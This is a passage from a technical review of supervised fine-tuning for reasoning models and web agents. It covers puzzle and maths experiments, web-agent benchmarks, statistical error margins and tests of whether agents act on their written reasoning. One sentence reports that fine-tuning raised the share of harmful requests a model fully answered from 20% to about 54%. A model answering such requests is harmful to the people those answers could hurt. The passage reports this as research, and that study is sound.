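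| Card game training | Familiar version | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Cards from 14 to 19 | Five cards | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 68 |
| Varied prompts | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Traces | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 | 0 / 0 |
| Varied prompts and traces | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 | 0 / 0 |
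| RL | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 | 5 / 0 |

On Sokoban, varied prompts raised success with numbered moves from zero to about 90%, and success in the fake environment fell to zero, as it should for a model that reads its instructions. Varied prompts did not help on harder puzzles, where most scores fell slightly. Training on traces raised scores on two-box puzzles from about a third to 57% and 58%, but models trained on traces alone still did badly when symbols replaced the names. Models trained with both varied prompts and traces handled the new names almost perfectly and did at least as well as any other version on the harder puzzles, though they still failed most puzzles that combined a larger grid with a second box.

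The card game results fit less well with the idea that fixed prompts are the main problem. The third column of scores shows Chu and colleagues' original test, in which face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. Varied prompts barely changed the scores, while traces alone raised both models to 86%. In the next column, the rule stays the same but some cards show numbers from 14 to 19, and models trained on answers alone scored 2%. This suggests that much of the failure on the original test may come from arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. Varied prompts help a great deal when face cards count as 5, a number the models know from other cards. Fixed prompts are therefore one cause of failure, but the missing reasoning looks like the bigger cause of the original card result.

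The new names in the test were also the same kind of change as the random words in training, which had taught the models to read that part of the prompt. The models might still ignore a part that never changed in training, such as a rule about which boxes count.

Another possible remedy is keeping the model close to its starting point during SFT, since several studies report that RL does this naturally. Lin and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the model's outputs and to its weights. Some settings helped. With the strongest penalty on weight changes, Llama scored between 48% and 67% under the new names. But that penalty also made it hard for the model to learn the task at all. Llama's score fell to 77% under the familiar names and was 15% on the card game.

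The comparison with RL deserves some caution. The RL runs on Sokoban were weak, with Llama reaching only 43% even on familiar puzzles. They rewarded moves that matched the search algorithm's choice, so a different move that was just as good would have earned almost nothing. RL also won one comparison outright, with Llama on five cards, and the reasoning traces came from a model that had itself learned the tasks through RL. The results therefore show that once some model has a working procedure, SFT can pass it on to another in a form that still works with new names and on some harder puzzles, but they don't show that a developer can do without RL.

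For each method, Lin and colleagues also report the checkpoint with the best average over these same tests, excluding the fake ones. A developer who can't test on the changed versions in advance might pick a worse checkpoint.

### Scores that fall before they rise

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* examines the effects of a long training run. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with no instruction tuning, on 20,480 maths problems. The larger Qwen3-32B had written the solutions, with long reasoning traces, and an automatic checker kept only those with correct answers. The researchers then tested the model on maths and on subjects that no demonstration covered. The table gives percentage scores on four of the tests, averaged over three runs. MATH500 tests maths, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science and IFEval tests whether the model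 follows explicit instructions. One pass over the data takes 80 updates.

| Updates | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 | 90.6 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 160 | 93.4 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 640 | 95.3 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

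After 20 updates, the model was worse than before training on all four tests. After one pass through the data, its maths had improved a lot and its programming and science a little, but its instruction-following was still worse than before training. After eight passes, every score was above its starting value. Some earlier studies stopped after about one pass, when the results would suggest that SFT on maths teaches maths and not much else.

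The response lengths suggest that, early on, the model had learned to write at length but not yet to reach an answer. At 20 updates it wrote over 23,000 tokens per science question, with a limit of 32,768, so many responses were probably cut off before they finished.

The researchers also counted phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "let me recheck", which usually mark a change of mind. At 40 updates, wrong answers to the science questions contained 25.7 of these phrases per thousand tokens, and right answers contained 14.7. By the end of training, the two rates were nearly equal, at 9.9 and 9.2. Early in training, the model used the vocabulary of self-correction without much benefit, which is surface imitation by most definitions, but more of the same training largely corrected this.

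Repetition itself helped. The researchers trained the model with either eight passes over 2,500 examples or one pass over 20,000, keeping the number of updates and the number of examples per update the same. Eight passes gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and one pass gave 46.8%. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the scores were 61.7% and 48.0%. If repetition mainly led the model to memorise particular solutions, it should have hurt performance on the science questions. Eight passes over all 20,000 examples did better still, with 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond and 66.0% on AIME24, which the researchers take as a sign that variety also helps. But that run processed eight times as many examples in total, so its advantage may partly come from the extra computation.

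Too much training can still lower performance. When the researchers doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and ran 16 passes, the programming score peaked at 51.3% and then dropped to 30.9%, well below the untrained model's score. Sixteen passes at the normal learning rate, gradually reduced as usual, caused no such drop.

This dip and recovery is the reverse of the pattern in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, where accuracy on changed versions of a task rose early and then declined. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, suggests that the findings may differ because the test tasks did. The demonstrations also differed. A model can fit short answers to one card game by learning a narrow rule, which further training strengthens, but thousands of long solutions to different problems are much harder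 to fit that way. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, how long to train depends heavily on what the demonstrations contain.

The researchers also ran GRPO on the same maths problems for the same number of updates, and it reached 19.7% on AIME24, compared with 66.0% for SFT. They do not treat this as a general ranking of the two methods, because SFT learned from a stronger model's solutions and the total computation differed.

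### Lessons from a number game

The most surprising result in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* involves Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 3, 7 and 25 can reach 46 with 25 + 7 × 3. The game requires almost no mathematical knowledge but usually takes some trial and error, and Qwen3-32B's traces for it are full of attempts, dead ends and checks.

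Training on 20,000 of these traces raised Qwen3-14B's score on MATH500 from 77.8% to 91.5%, and on AIME24 from 14.7% to 41.7%. Its programming score rose from 37.5% to 43.8%, and its score on the science questions from 41.8% to 53.0%. The researchers trained another copy on the real maths problems with the exploratory thinking cut, leaving only tidy step-by-step solutions. That copy scored 82.4% on MATH500 and 17.0% on AIME24. Training on the number game, Countdown, with full traces therefore improved the model's maths more than training on real maths problems without them. However, the copy trained on tidy solutions followed instructions better than the Countdown copy, which became slightly worse at this than the untrained model.

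The model can't have learned any geometry or chemistry from Countdown. The researchers attribute the transfer to those subjects to general procedures the model learned, such as breaking a problem into parts, going back after a dead end and checking the result. If they are right, this is close to what defenders of SFT mean by reusing a procedure.

But the model may have known these procedures already. Pretraining exposes a model to a lot of worked reasoning, and a few thousand Countdown games might only prompt it to think at length before answering. Yu and colleagues describe an experiment in which just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning, which would be strange if the model were learning the method from those examples. They also describe a study in which scrambling the structure of traces did more harm than corrupting their content. Together these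 results suggest that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its correctness, and that SFT partly brings out an ability the model already has.

The results for InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that is weaker at maths, fit that reading. Fine-tuning on Countdown raised its MATH500 score only from 53.7% to 54.5%, while fine-tuning on traces from real maths problems raised it to 80.3%. The researchers think a model can use general procedures only if it already knows enough about the subject.

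An agent that copes with change may be just as useful whether training created that ability or brought it out of the base model. The difference matters when the base model lacks the ability. Pretraining data contain many worked maths problems and probably far fewer step-by-step records of people using websites, so the same number of demonstrations may bring out much less in a web agent than in a model trained on a number game.

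The choice of solutions also mattered. When the researchers trained on the same maths problems with short human-written solutions of mixed quality, some of which skipped steps, the programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4% and the instruction-following score from 64.2% to 52.8%. Both scores rose when they used Qwen3-32B's tidy solutions instead. The researchers attribute this difference to quality. The similarity between one Qwen model's writing and what another already produces might also explain it, since Yu and colleagues report that traces rewritten by a language model can beat human-made ones even when the rewritten traces contain errors.

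A trace also needs more than correctness to be useful. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared traces from two strong teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. Students trained on the DeepSeek traces reached a much lower training loss but did worse on reasoning benchmarks than students trained on the gpt-oss traces. Removing the traces that branched most often into new approaches improved students' performance by an average of 3.6% across five benchmarks. Students can evidently copy too much exploration as well as too little, and their training loss does not reveal this.

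Fine-tuning on the long maths traces also made Qwen3-14B less safe, raising the share of harmful requests it fully answered from 20.0% to 53.7%.

### What smaller models pick up

The third condition in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* is the student's capability. The researchers trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same maths traces for eight passes each. The scores are percentages before and after training.

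| Parameters | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Tokens per GPQA response, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 58.9 → 56.2 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 28,200 |
| 4 billion | 70.8 → 86.2 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 18,800 |
| 8 billion | 76.8 → 90.1 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 14,000 |
| 14 billion | 77.8 → 95.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 9,000 |

The smallest model got slightly worse even at maths, which it was trained on, while the other three improved throughout the table. The 14-billion-parameter model gained the most on maths and programming and gave the shortest responses after training. The 4-billion-parameter model gained slightly more on science, but started from a much lower score.

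On one number theory problem, the largest model checked each candidate, confirmed the result with a second method and gave the correct answer, 3. The smallest model found the right candidates early on but then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens, copying the look of careful checking without settling anything.

The researchers also measured how well these two models predicted the teacher's words in eleven long training traces. The large model was clearly better at predicting words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which tend to come where a line of reasoning concludes or changes direction. The researchers conclude that the small model learned to carry out local calculations but not when to reconsider or try something else. Eleven traces is a small sample, and "therefore" may rank high partly because it is common in mathematical writing,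 but the pattern fits the small model's endless checking.

The small model did poorly partly because it often failed to finish its responses. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the model's 9.4% must mean that many responses contained no usable answer. This is expected when responses average 28,200 tokens and the limit is 32,768. The 4-billion-parameter model also scored below chance before training, so part of its large gain may come from finishing its answers.

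The smallest model still improved on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 22.0% to 33.7%. It learned more from the tidy solutions without the long traces, which raised its science score from 14.3% to 27.1% and its instruction-following from 35.0% to 40.6%, while its maths held steady. The long traces suited this model poorly, even though they were the best demonstrations for the largest model's maths, science and programming. Yu and colleagues list remedies that other researchers have tried, such as mixing in short traces or having a medium-sized model learn from the large teacher and then teach the small model.

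This is relevant to web agents because their developers often use small student models, such as the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models in the studies by Ishmam and Marino and in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*. Models of those sizes did benefit from the maths traces. But the InternLM result shows that parameter count is a poor guide to capability, and a model strong enough for maths may be weak at navigating websites.

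### An earlier warning about style

Researchers worried about this kind of imitation before reasoning traces became common training data. In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly conversations that people had shared online.

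Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model dropped from 20 to 15 after training on the shared conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the model did so 13% of the time before training on the conversations and up to 81% afterward, almost the same rate as a second response from ChatGPT. Its answers sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT's but were often wrong, which crowdworkers without expertise tended not to notice.

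Narrower training worked better. The same model scored 27 after training on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions. So few examples can't have contained most of the facts in the test. More likely, the model learned to answer briefly from what it already knew. The test counts only exact matches, which would penalise a chatty reply. This agrees with Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning mostly helps a model extract knowledge it got from pretraining. They found that a larger base model improved results far more than more imitation data did.

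That history supports a narrower conclusion than the one often drawn from it, that demonstrations teach only style. The models trained for a single pass on chat responses without long reasoning traces, and their clearest failure was on facts, which no procedure can supply. Almost every condition for success identified in later research was missing. The finding about base models has held up well, since the results from the four sizes of Qwen3 are close to it. The warning about appearances has also held up. A trace full of "wait" and "let me check" can persuade a reader that a model is reasoning carefully, but the smallest Qwen3 model wrote such traces while getting worse at maths.

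### How far puzzles are from websites

All of this evidence comes from puzzles and from questions that take a single response. Even Sokoban, the one task with many steps, is much simpler than an online shop. The model sees the whole grid at every move and has four actions, so it doesn't have to remember a page it can no longer see or press a button to find out what it does, as it might in a shop.

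Variation is also easier to supply in a puzzle than on a website. Lin and colleagues knew that the names of the moves would change, so they could randomise them. A developer can likewise randomise the identifiers on a web page, but can't list in advance everything a redesign might alter. Ishmam and Marino found that training on several designs of a website helps with an unseen design. This is an encouraging sign that the approach carries over, although their designs were all versions of the same sites.

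Backtracking also works differently on a website. In a maths trace, the model can abandon a bad idea by writing "wait" and starting again, losing only some tokens. A web agent can't cancel an order it has placed by rethinking it. Even if it has only put the wrong kettle in the basket, it has to notice the mistake from the page, find the control that removes the kettle and check that the basket has changed. Demonstrations of good mathematical reasoning don't show any of those steps.

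## What a test of generalisation can and cannot show

A good score on new tasks rules out only the shortcuts that would have failed on those tasks. In the toy shop, an agent that always types into element 12 would pass a test on new products but fail once the gift-card link was added. Researchers could call either one a test of generalisation.

### What each kind of test rules out

Tests of web agents differ mainly in what the training data left out.

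| New in the test | Example | Shortcut it rules out | Shortcut it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, on a familiar task | Buying a toaster instead of a kettle | Replaying a recorded run exactly | Memorised identifiers, positions and order of steps |
| Task, on a familiar site | Returning a kettle, after demonstrations of purchases only | Replaying the steps of one task | Knowing where this site keeps its menus and buttons |
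| Version of a familiar site | The same shop after a redesign | Memorised layout and identifiers | Names and content that survive the redesign |
| Site, in a familiar domain | Another kitchen shop | Knowledge of one particular site | Habits that suit most shops, such as looking for a basket at the top right |
| Domain | A doctor's booking page | Habits that suit only shops | Habits that suit most websites, and anything the model knew before fine-tuning |

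Some of the shortcuts in the last column are harmless. For example, people also look for the basket at the top right, and an agent that does so will find it on most shopping sites.

The rows are not in strict order of difficulty. A redesign like those in *TIMEWARP* can change more than a move to a new site does, because two shops that run on the same software may have nearly identical pages. None of these tests shows whether an agent acts on its reasoning trace. Researchers can check that only by altering the trace.

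The test tasks may also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to training. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* counts each combination of a task and a random seed as a goal. On WorkArena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers did not train, completed 52.5% of the held-out goals and 70.0% of the held-out tasks. GPT-4o also did better on the held-out tasks, although Qwen-2.5-72B did worse. A trained agent with equal scores on both might therefore have carried over less of its training to the held-out tasks than it appears.

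### Mind2Web's three splits

Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) built three of these levels into one dataset, *Mind2Web*. They recorded people carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, and used 1,009 of those tasks, from 73 sites, for training. The cross-task split has new tasks, mostly on the training sites. The cross-website split has new sites in domains seen in training, and the cross-domain split has tasks from two categories held out of training, Information and Service.

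The table shows the percentage of steps on which a model chose both the right element and the right operation. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL on the training tasks and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only three examples in the prompt.

| Split | Test tasks | Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (50 tasks per split) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 252 | 52.0 | 17.4 | 36.2 |
| Cross-website | 177 | 38.9 | 16.2 | 30.1 |
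| Cross-domain | 912 | 39.6 | 18.6 | 26.4 |

The fine-tuned model scored 13 points lower on new sites than on familiar ones, but its score did not drop further on new domains. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes mostly from differences in website design, not subject matter. The other two models' scores provide a rough check on whether the new sites were harder. GPT-3.5 lost about 1 point and GPT-4 about 6, so harder tasks might explain some of the fine-tuned model's drop, but probably not most of it.

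The cross-task score may be too high, though. *AdaptAgent* (2024) reports that many cross-task test tasks closely resemble training tasks, and rebuilds the split to include the least similar ones. Part of the 13-point drop may therefore come from the absence of near-repeats of training tasks rather than from unfamiliar pages.

Mind2Web also tests each step separately rather than as part of a complete run. At each step, the model receives a saved page and the correct actions so far, so a mistake never leads it to an unfamiliar page. An action that would have worked counts as wrong if the person who recorded the task did something else. Even with its earlier mistakes corrected, the fine-tuned model got every step right on only about 5% of cross-task and cross-website tasks and 3% of cross-domain tasks.

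### Self-hosted sites and live ones

Later benchmarks let agents act freely, either on websites that researchers host themselves or on the live web. *WebArena* (2023) uses self-hosted sites, so every agent starts from the same pages and no site blocks it or changes between tests. Its 812 tasks cover only six sites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, GitLab, a map and Wikipedia. The sites run on real open-source software with data from real websites.

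*VisualAgentBench* (2024) introduced WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena that many studies use. Each of its 165 tasks uses a single site, and the researchers repaired the checks for 30 of them by hand. It also comes with 1,186 training examples. An agent trained on those examples faces new tasks on familiar sites, which is a much weaker test of generalisation than tasks on a new site.

*WorkArena* (2024) tests agents on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to handle equipment orders and support requests. Agents work on remote copies, and software can verify whether they succeeded. The basic level has 33 tasks, each with many variants, and *WorkArena++* (2024) adds two harder levels that combine several skills. WorkArena is a new platform for an agent trained on WebArena's sites. But the agents in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* trained on WorkArena itself, so it could test them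 only on new goals and new tasks. A reader therefore can't tell from a benchmark's name alone which kind of generalisation a score measures.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) sampled 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks for *An Illusion of Progress?* and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated solutions. Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, far more variety than any self-hosted benchmark offers. The pages also include the pop-ups and clutter that real users meet. But the researchers can't reset these sites or stop them from changing. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) used only 220 of the tasks because some sites block agents.

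Live tasks can also have unintended shortcuts. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that ran a Google search, opened a result and did nothing else on the website. It solved 51% of a sample from WebVoyager, an older live benchmark, and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. In their main tests, they started each agent on the right website and told it not to use Google.

Scoring is difficult in both settings. Automatic checkers on self-hosted sites often reject correct work. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the runs marked as failures for GPT-5.5 under four set-ups. It found 9 to 14 successes in each, which raised the model's scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Because the audit covered only failures, its corrections could not lower a score. *WebArena Verified* addresses the problem by auditing all 812 tasks and replacing loose text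 matching with stricter checks of answers and site data.

Tasks on live sites rarely have a fixed correct answer, so researchers rely on people or a language model to judge success. On Online-Mind2Web, people judged OpenAI's Operator agent successful on 61.3% of tasks. With Xue and colleagues' automatic judge, the success rate for the same runs was 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with o4-mini. Changing the judge's model between two evaluations could therefore hide or create a 13-point improvement.

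### Scores in late 2026

The best agents now complete most tasks on these benchmarks. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) reports that on WebArena-Verified, NorthCUA-Pro, an agent trained with RL, completed 73.9% of tasks and Kimi-K3 completed 71.6%. NorthCUA-Pro completed 76.3% of the tasks on a single site but only 35.4% (17 of 48) of those that span several sites. WebArena-Lite omits the multi-site tasks, so scores on it don't reflect this weakness.

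A live benchmark need not be harder than a self-hosted one. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4 scores 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which is live, and 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, which is self-hosted. However, Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a page that collects reported scores, warns that entries use different judges. Small models fine-tuned on demonstrations score much lower. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports 38.0% on Online-Mind2Web for a 9-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning alone, a gain of 9.3 points.

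Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. On the 300 tasks of *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the two best systems, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each score 62.3%.

### Other explanations for a gain

A fine-tuned agent may do well on a site that no demonstration covered because the model learned about the site in pretraining. GitLab and ServiceNow have years of public documentation, which language models' training data probably includes. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) found that Qwen3.5-9B completed 33.3% of basic WorkArena tasks, which run on ServiceNow, before they fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning might teach such a model a general procedure, or it might only help the model use what it has already learned about ServiceNow.

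Researchers can control which sites they add in fine-tuning. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* excludes training sites that also appear in the test. *Back to Basics* (2026) trains on sites that reuse WebArena's forum and GitLab data, and it also reports results without those parts of the benchmark. But nobody can remove a site from a finished model's pretraining, so a cleaner test would use sites built after the model's training data ends. Even an agent with no extra training may have seen a site before the test. *WebChallenger* (2026) describes an agent that explores all of a benchmark's websites beforehand and keeps what it finds in memory.

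A gain can also come from learning the output format. Agents have to write their actions in an exact syntax, so a model that chooses the right button still fails if it writes the command incorrectly. In one of Gan and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.5 worked out the requested driving time but failed because it wrote its final action in an invalid form. Demonstrations can correct such errors on every site because the syntax stays the same.

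Learning the action format may explain part of Lù and Reddy's results on MiniWoB, a set of short exercises in clicking, typing and form-filling. Fine-tuning raised their 2-billion-parameter model from 11.8% to 38.6%, while the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models, which started above 60%, each gained 5.8 points. A model that starts near 12% on such simple exercises may have trouble with the syntax as well as the tasks. Researchers could test this by counting invalid actions separately, or by showing the model a few examples of the format before fine-tuning.

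Comparisons between papers are especially risky because agents use different software and receive pages in different forms. Gan and colleagues also tested an untrained Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 13.9% on WebArena-Lite, while Lù and Reddy report 31.0% for the same model on 381 WebArena tasks. The tasks differed, and so did the input: Gan and colleagues gave the model simplified page code, whereas Lù and Reddy gave it an accessibility tree and a screenshot. The 17-point difference in scores is larger than the 10.5 points that Lù and Reddy gained from fine-tuning. Software that kept a structured memory raised Gan and colleagues' score to 18.8% without changing the model's weights.

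The agent software can change a model's score on identical tasks. Princeton's HAL leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 36.7% on Online-Mind2Web with *SeeAct* and 40.0% with *Browser Use*. *Surfer 2* (2025) adds instructions for each category of WebArena task, which many other agents do not receive. Shared software such as BrowserGym removes many of these differences, so comparisons within one study are far more trustworthy than comparisons between studies.

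A trained agent's score should also be compared with the untrained model's, because the final score alone doesn't show whether training made the agent worse. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues' agent, for instance, scored slightly higher on simple WorkArena tasks before training than after. *Back to Basics* reports a clearer loss. Practice on isolated web operations raised an agent's score on those operations from 55.3% to 80.3%, but its score on the complete tasks in WebArena-Lite fell from 27.1% to 20.3%.

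### How much could be chance

Suppose an agent completes 66 of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, or 40%. If those tasks are a random sample of the ones it might face, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{165}} \approx 0.038.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 7.5 percentage points, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly lie between 32.5% and 47.5%. The margin for the difference between two agents is wider, at about 10.6 points if each scores near 40% on a separate sample of 165 tasks. Halving either margin requires four times as many tasks.

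Many reported gaps are smaller than the margin of error. NorthCUA-Pro leads Kimi-K3 by 2.3 points on 812 tasks, where the margin for two separate samples would be about 4.3 points. Four of the six agents that Xue and colleagues tested scored between 28.0% and 30.7% on 300 tasks, which is too close to rank them.

Running both agents on the same tasks helps, because some tasks are hard for almost any agent. With separate samples, one agent might simply draw more of the hard tasks. With the same tasks, only those on which the agents disagree affect the comparison. If the new agent solves $b$ tasks that the old one fails, and fails $c$ tasks that the old one solves, the standard error of the difference is approximately

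$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the old agent solves 66 tasks and the new one 78, a gain of 7.3 points. If the new agent solves 15 tasks that the old one failed and fails 3 that the old one solved, the margin of error is 4.9 points, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. If those numbers are 45 and 33, the totals are the same but the margin is 10.4 points, and the gain could easily be chance. Pairing therefore helps most when the agents solve mostly the same tasks, as a model often does before and after light fine-tuning. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing these paired differences along with the scores.

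When Gan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 written guidance on how to do the tasks, the corrected number it solved rose from 57 to 63. It solved 20 tasks it had failed without the guidance, and failed 14 it had solved. If the guidance made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur 39% of the time.

They ran each task once per set-up, so some of those changes may come from randomness in the agent. *evalci* (2026) notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several attempts at each task reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining averaging with paired comparisons makes it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

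Extra variants of the same task add less information than they appear to. Lù and Reddy tested WorkArena's 33 basic tasks in 330 episodes. Their 9-billion-parameter agent completed 96.7% of the ordering episodes and 1.7% of the filtering ones, so variants of a task tend to succeed or fail together. At an overall score of 40%, the margin of error lies somewhere between 5.3 points, if all 330 episodes were independent, and 16.7 points, if all ten variants of each task always had the same result and the test was equivalent to 33 episodes.

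The same problem applies to websites. All WorkArena tasks take place on ServiceNow, so they show how an agent performs on only one new platform, however many tasks it attempts. WebArena has six sites and Online-Mind2Web has 136. This larger number of sites is probably the best reason to use a live benchmark despite its changing pages and unreliable judges. None of these margins account for the differences between training runs that D'Amour and colleagues found under stress tests.

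## Whether trained agents act on the reasoning they write

An agent's written reasoning usually fits the action that follows it. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, read 120 trajectories from three agents that fix software bugs. They judged that the action followed from the thought before it in 96.3% to 98.6% of steps, depending on the agent. Mismatches were more common in failed runs. For the agent OpenHands, they made up 3.5% of steps in failed runs and 1.0% in successful ones. Another agent, RepairAgent, once set out to refine a plausible fix but submitted an empty one, and the run continued for over 30 more steps.

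Agreement between a trace and an action doesn't show that the trace caused the action, since a model that can predict the action from the page alone may still write a matching thought first. To test whether the trace affects the action, researchers have to remove or change it. The most direct experiments of this kind used household tasks, science tasks, function calls, mazes and maths problems, but no websites.

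### Acting without a trace

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on successful runs by GPT-5.4 in three environments. ALFWorld describes a house in text and sets chores, such as cooling a tomato and putting it in the microwave. ScienceWorld is also text-based and sets elementary-school science tasks. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. In the two text worlds, the prompt contains the goal, the latest observations and actions, and the currently available actions.

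At each step, the researchers could compare the model's CoT action, given after a trace, with its prompt action, given without one.

As training went on, prompt actions and CoT actions both matched the teacher's actions more often on runs held back from training, and the gap between them stayed about the same. On ALFWorld tasks that differed from the training tasks, the difference in success between agents that always used prompt actions and agents that always used CoT actions also stayed flat.

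Success over a whole run is a noisy measure because one bad step can spoil many good ones. GPT-5.4 therefore also compared both actions at the same step and judged which was better. It preferred the CoT action at a stable rate throughout training. GPT-5.4 was also the teacher, which could bias its judgments, but they matched people's in 93 of the 100 examples the researchers checked.

Writing a trace helped at every stage, but training did not increase the benefit. Most of the improvement from training also appeared when the model wrote no trace.

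The two actions also agreed with each other more often as training went on. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if each action matches the teacher's 90% of the time, the two must agree with each other at least 80% of the time, whatever the model does with its trace.

### Replacing the trace

In their substitution test, Liu and colleagues inserted all or part of a randomly chosen trace that supported a different action. Later checkpoints more often kept the action that the prompt alone had produced. The trend appeared in all three environments and in a Llama model. It also appeared in models trained with GRPO, so it isn't specific to SFT.

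Models were also often less influenced by the new trace on unfamiliar kinds of task. The researchers suggest that a model's own reasoning is poorer on such tasks, so it relies on the prompt instead.

Greater resistance is not necessarily a fault, because a random trace about a tomato may make no sense in a task about a lamp, and a good agent should ignore it. Agents should presumably ignore such traces more often as they get better at their tasks. A fairer test would change one detail of the model's own trace, such as the cabinet it names, so that the new trace still made sense. The results do show that a trace has less effect on the action later in training.

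### The pull of a long prompt

Liu and colleagues think the cause is that an agent's prompt is much longer than its trace. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight that sets how much that token contributes. Nearly 80% of the attention went to the prompt when the models wrote their actions.

Training corrections flow back through the same weights. Let $\alpha_{t,i}$ be the attention that token $t$ of the action gives to an earlier token $i$, and $v_i$ the vector that token $i$ contributes. Within one attention head, the loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ changes with $v_i$ at the rate

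$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial v_i} = \alpha_{t,i}\,\delta_t,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the same for every earlier token. Tokens that get more attention therefore get a larger share of the correction. The researchers also measured gradients directly, and the prompt received between 72.7% and 84.6% of the total across three model sizes and three environments. If the prompt already predicts the action, they argue, training mostly strengthens the direct link from prompt to action.

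These figures are totals, so they don't show that the models neglected their traces. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens and a trace has 100. If the prompt gets 80% of the attention, each trace token still gets five times as much as each prompt token. The researchers also report that more than half of the most-attended positions were in the prompt, and conclude that the prompt's length alone can't explain its dominance. But in this example, a model that spread its attention at random would have about 95% of those positions in the prompt, because the prompt contains about 95% of the tokens. The measurements fit the explanation but give it little independent support.

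The researchers also tested maths, medical and science questions, which have short prompts. As their explanation predicts, agreement between answers given with and without a trace did not increase much during training on these questions. However, prompt length is not the only difference between these questions and household chores. A model can often tell which drawer to open next from the last few observations, but it can rarely solve a competition maths problem without working through it.

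### Dropping the loss on some actions

If training on actions strengthens the shortcut, training on fewer of them should weaken it. Liu and colleagues therefore removed the loss on action tokens in a random 30% of the training examples. In the SFT notation above, those examples kept the trace term $\log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid x_t)$ and dropped the action term $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t, c_t)$. The model still learned to write the tag that ends the trace, and therefore when to act.

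The table gives scores between 0 and 1 for Qwen3-8B after SFT.

| Examples without action loss | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
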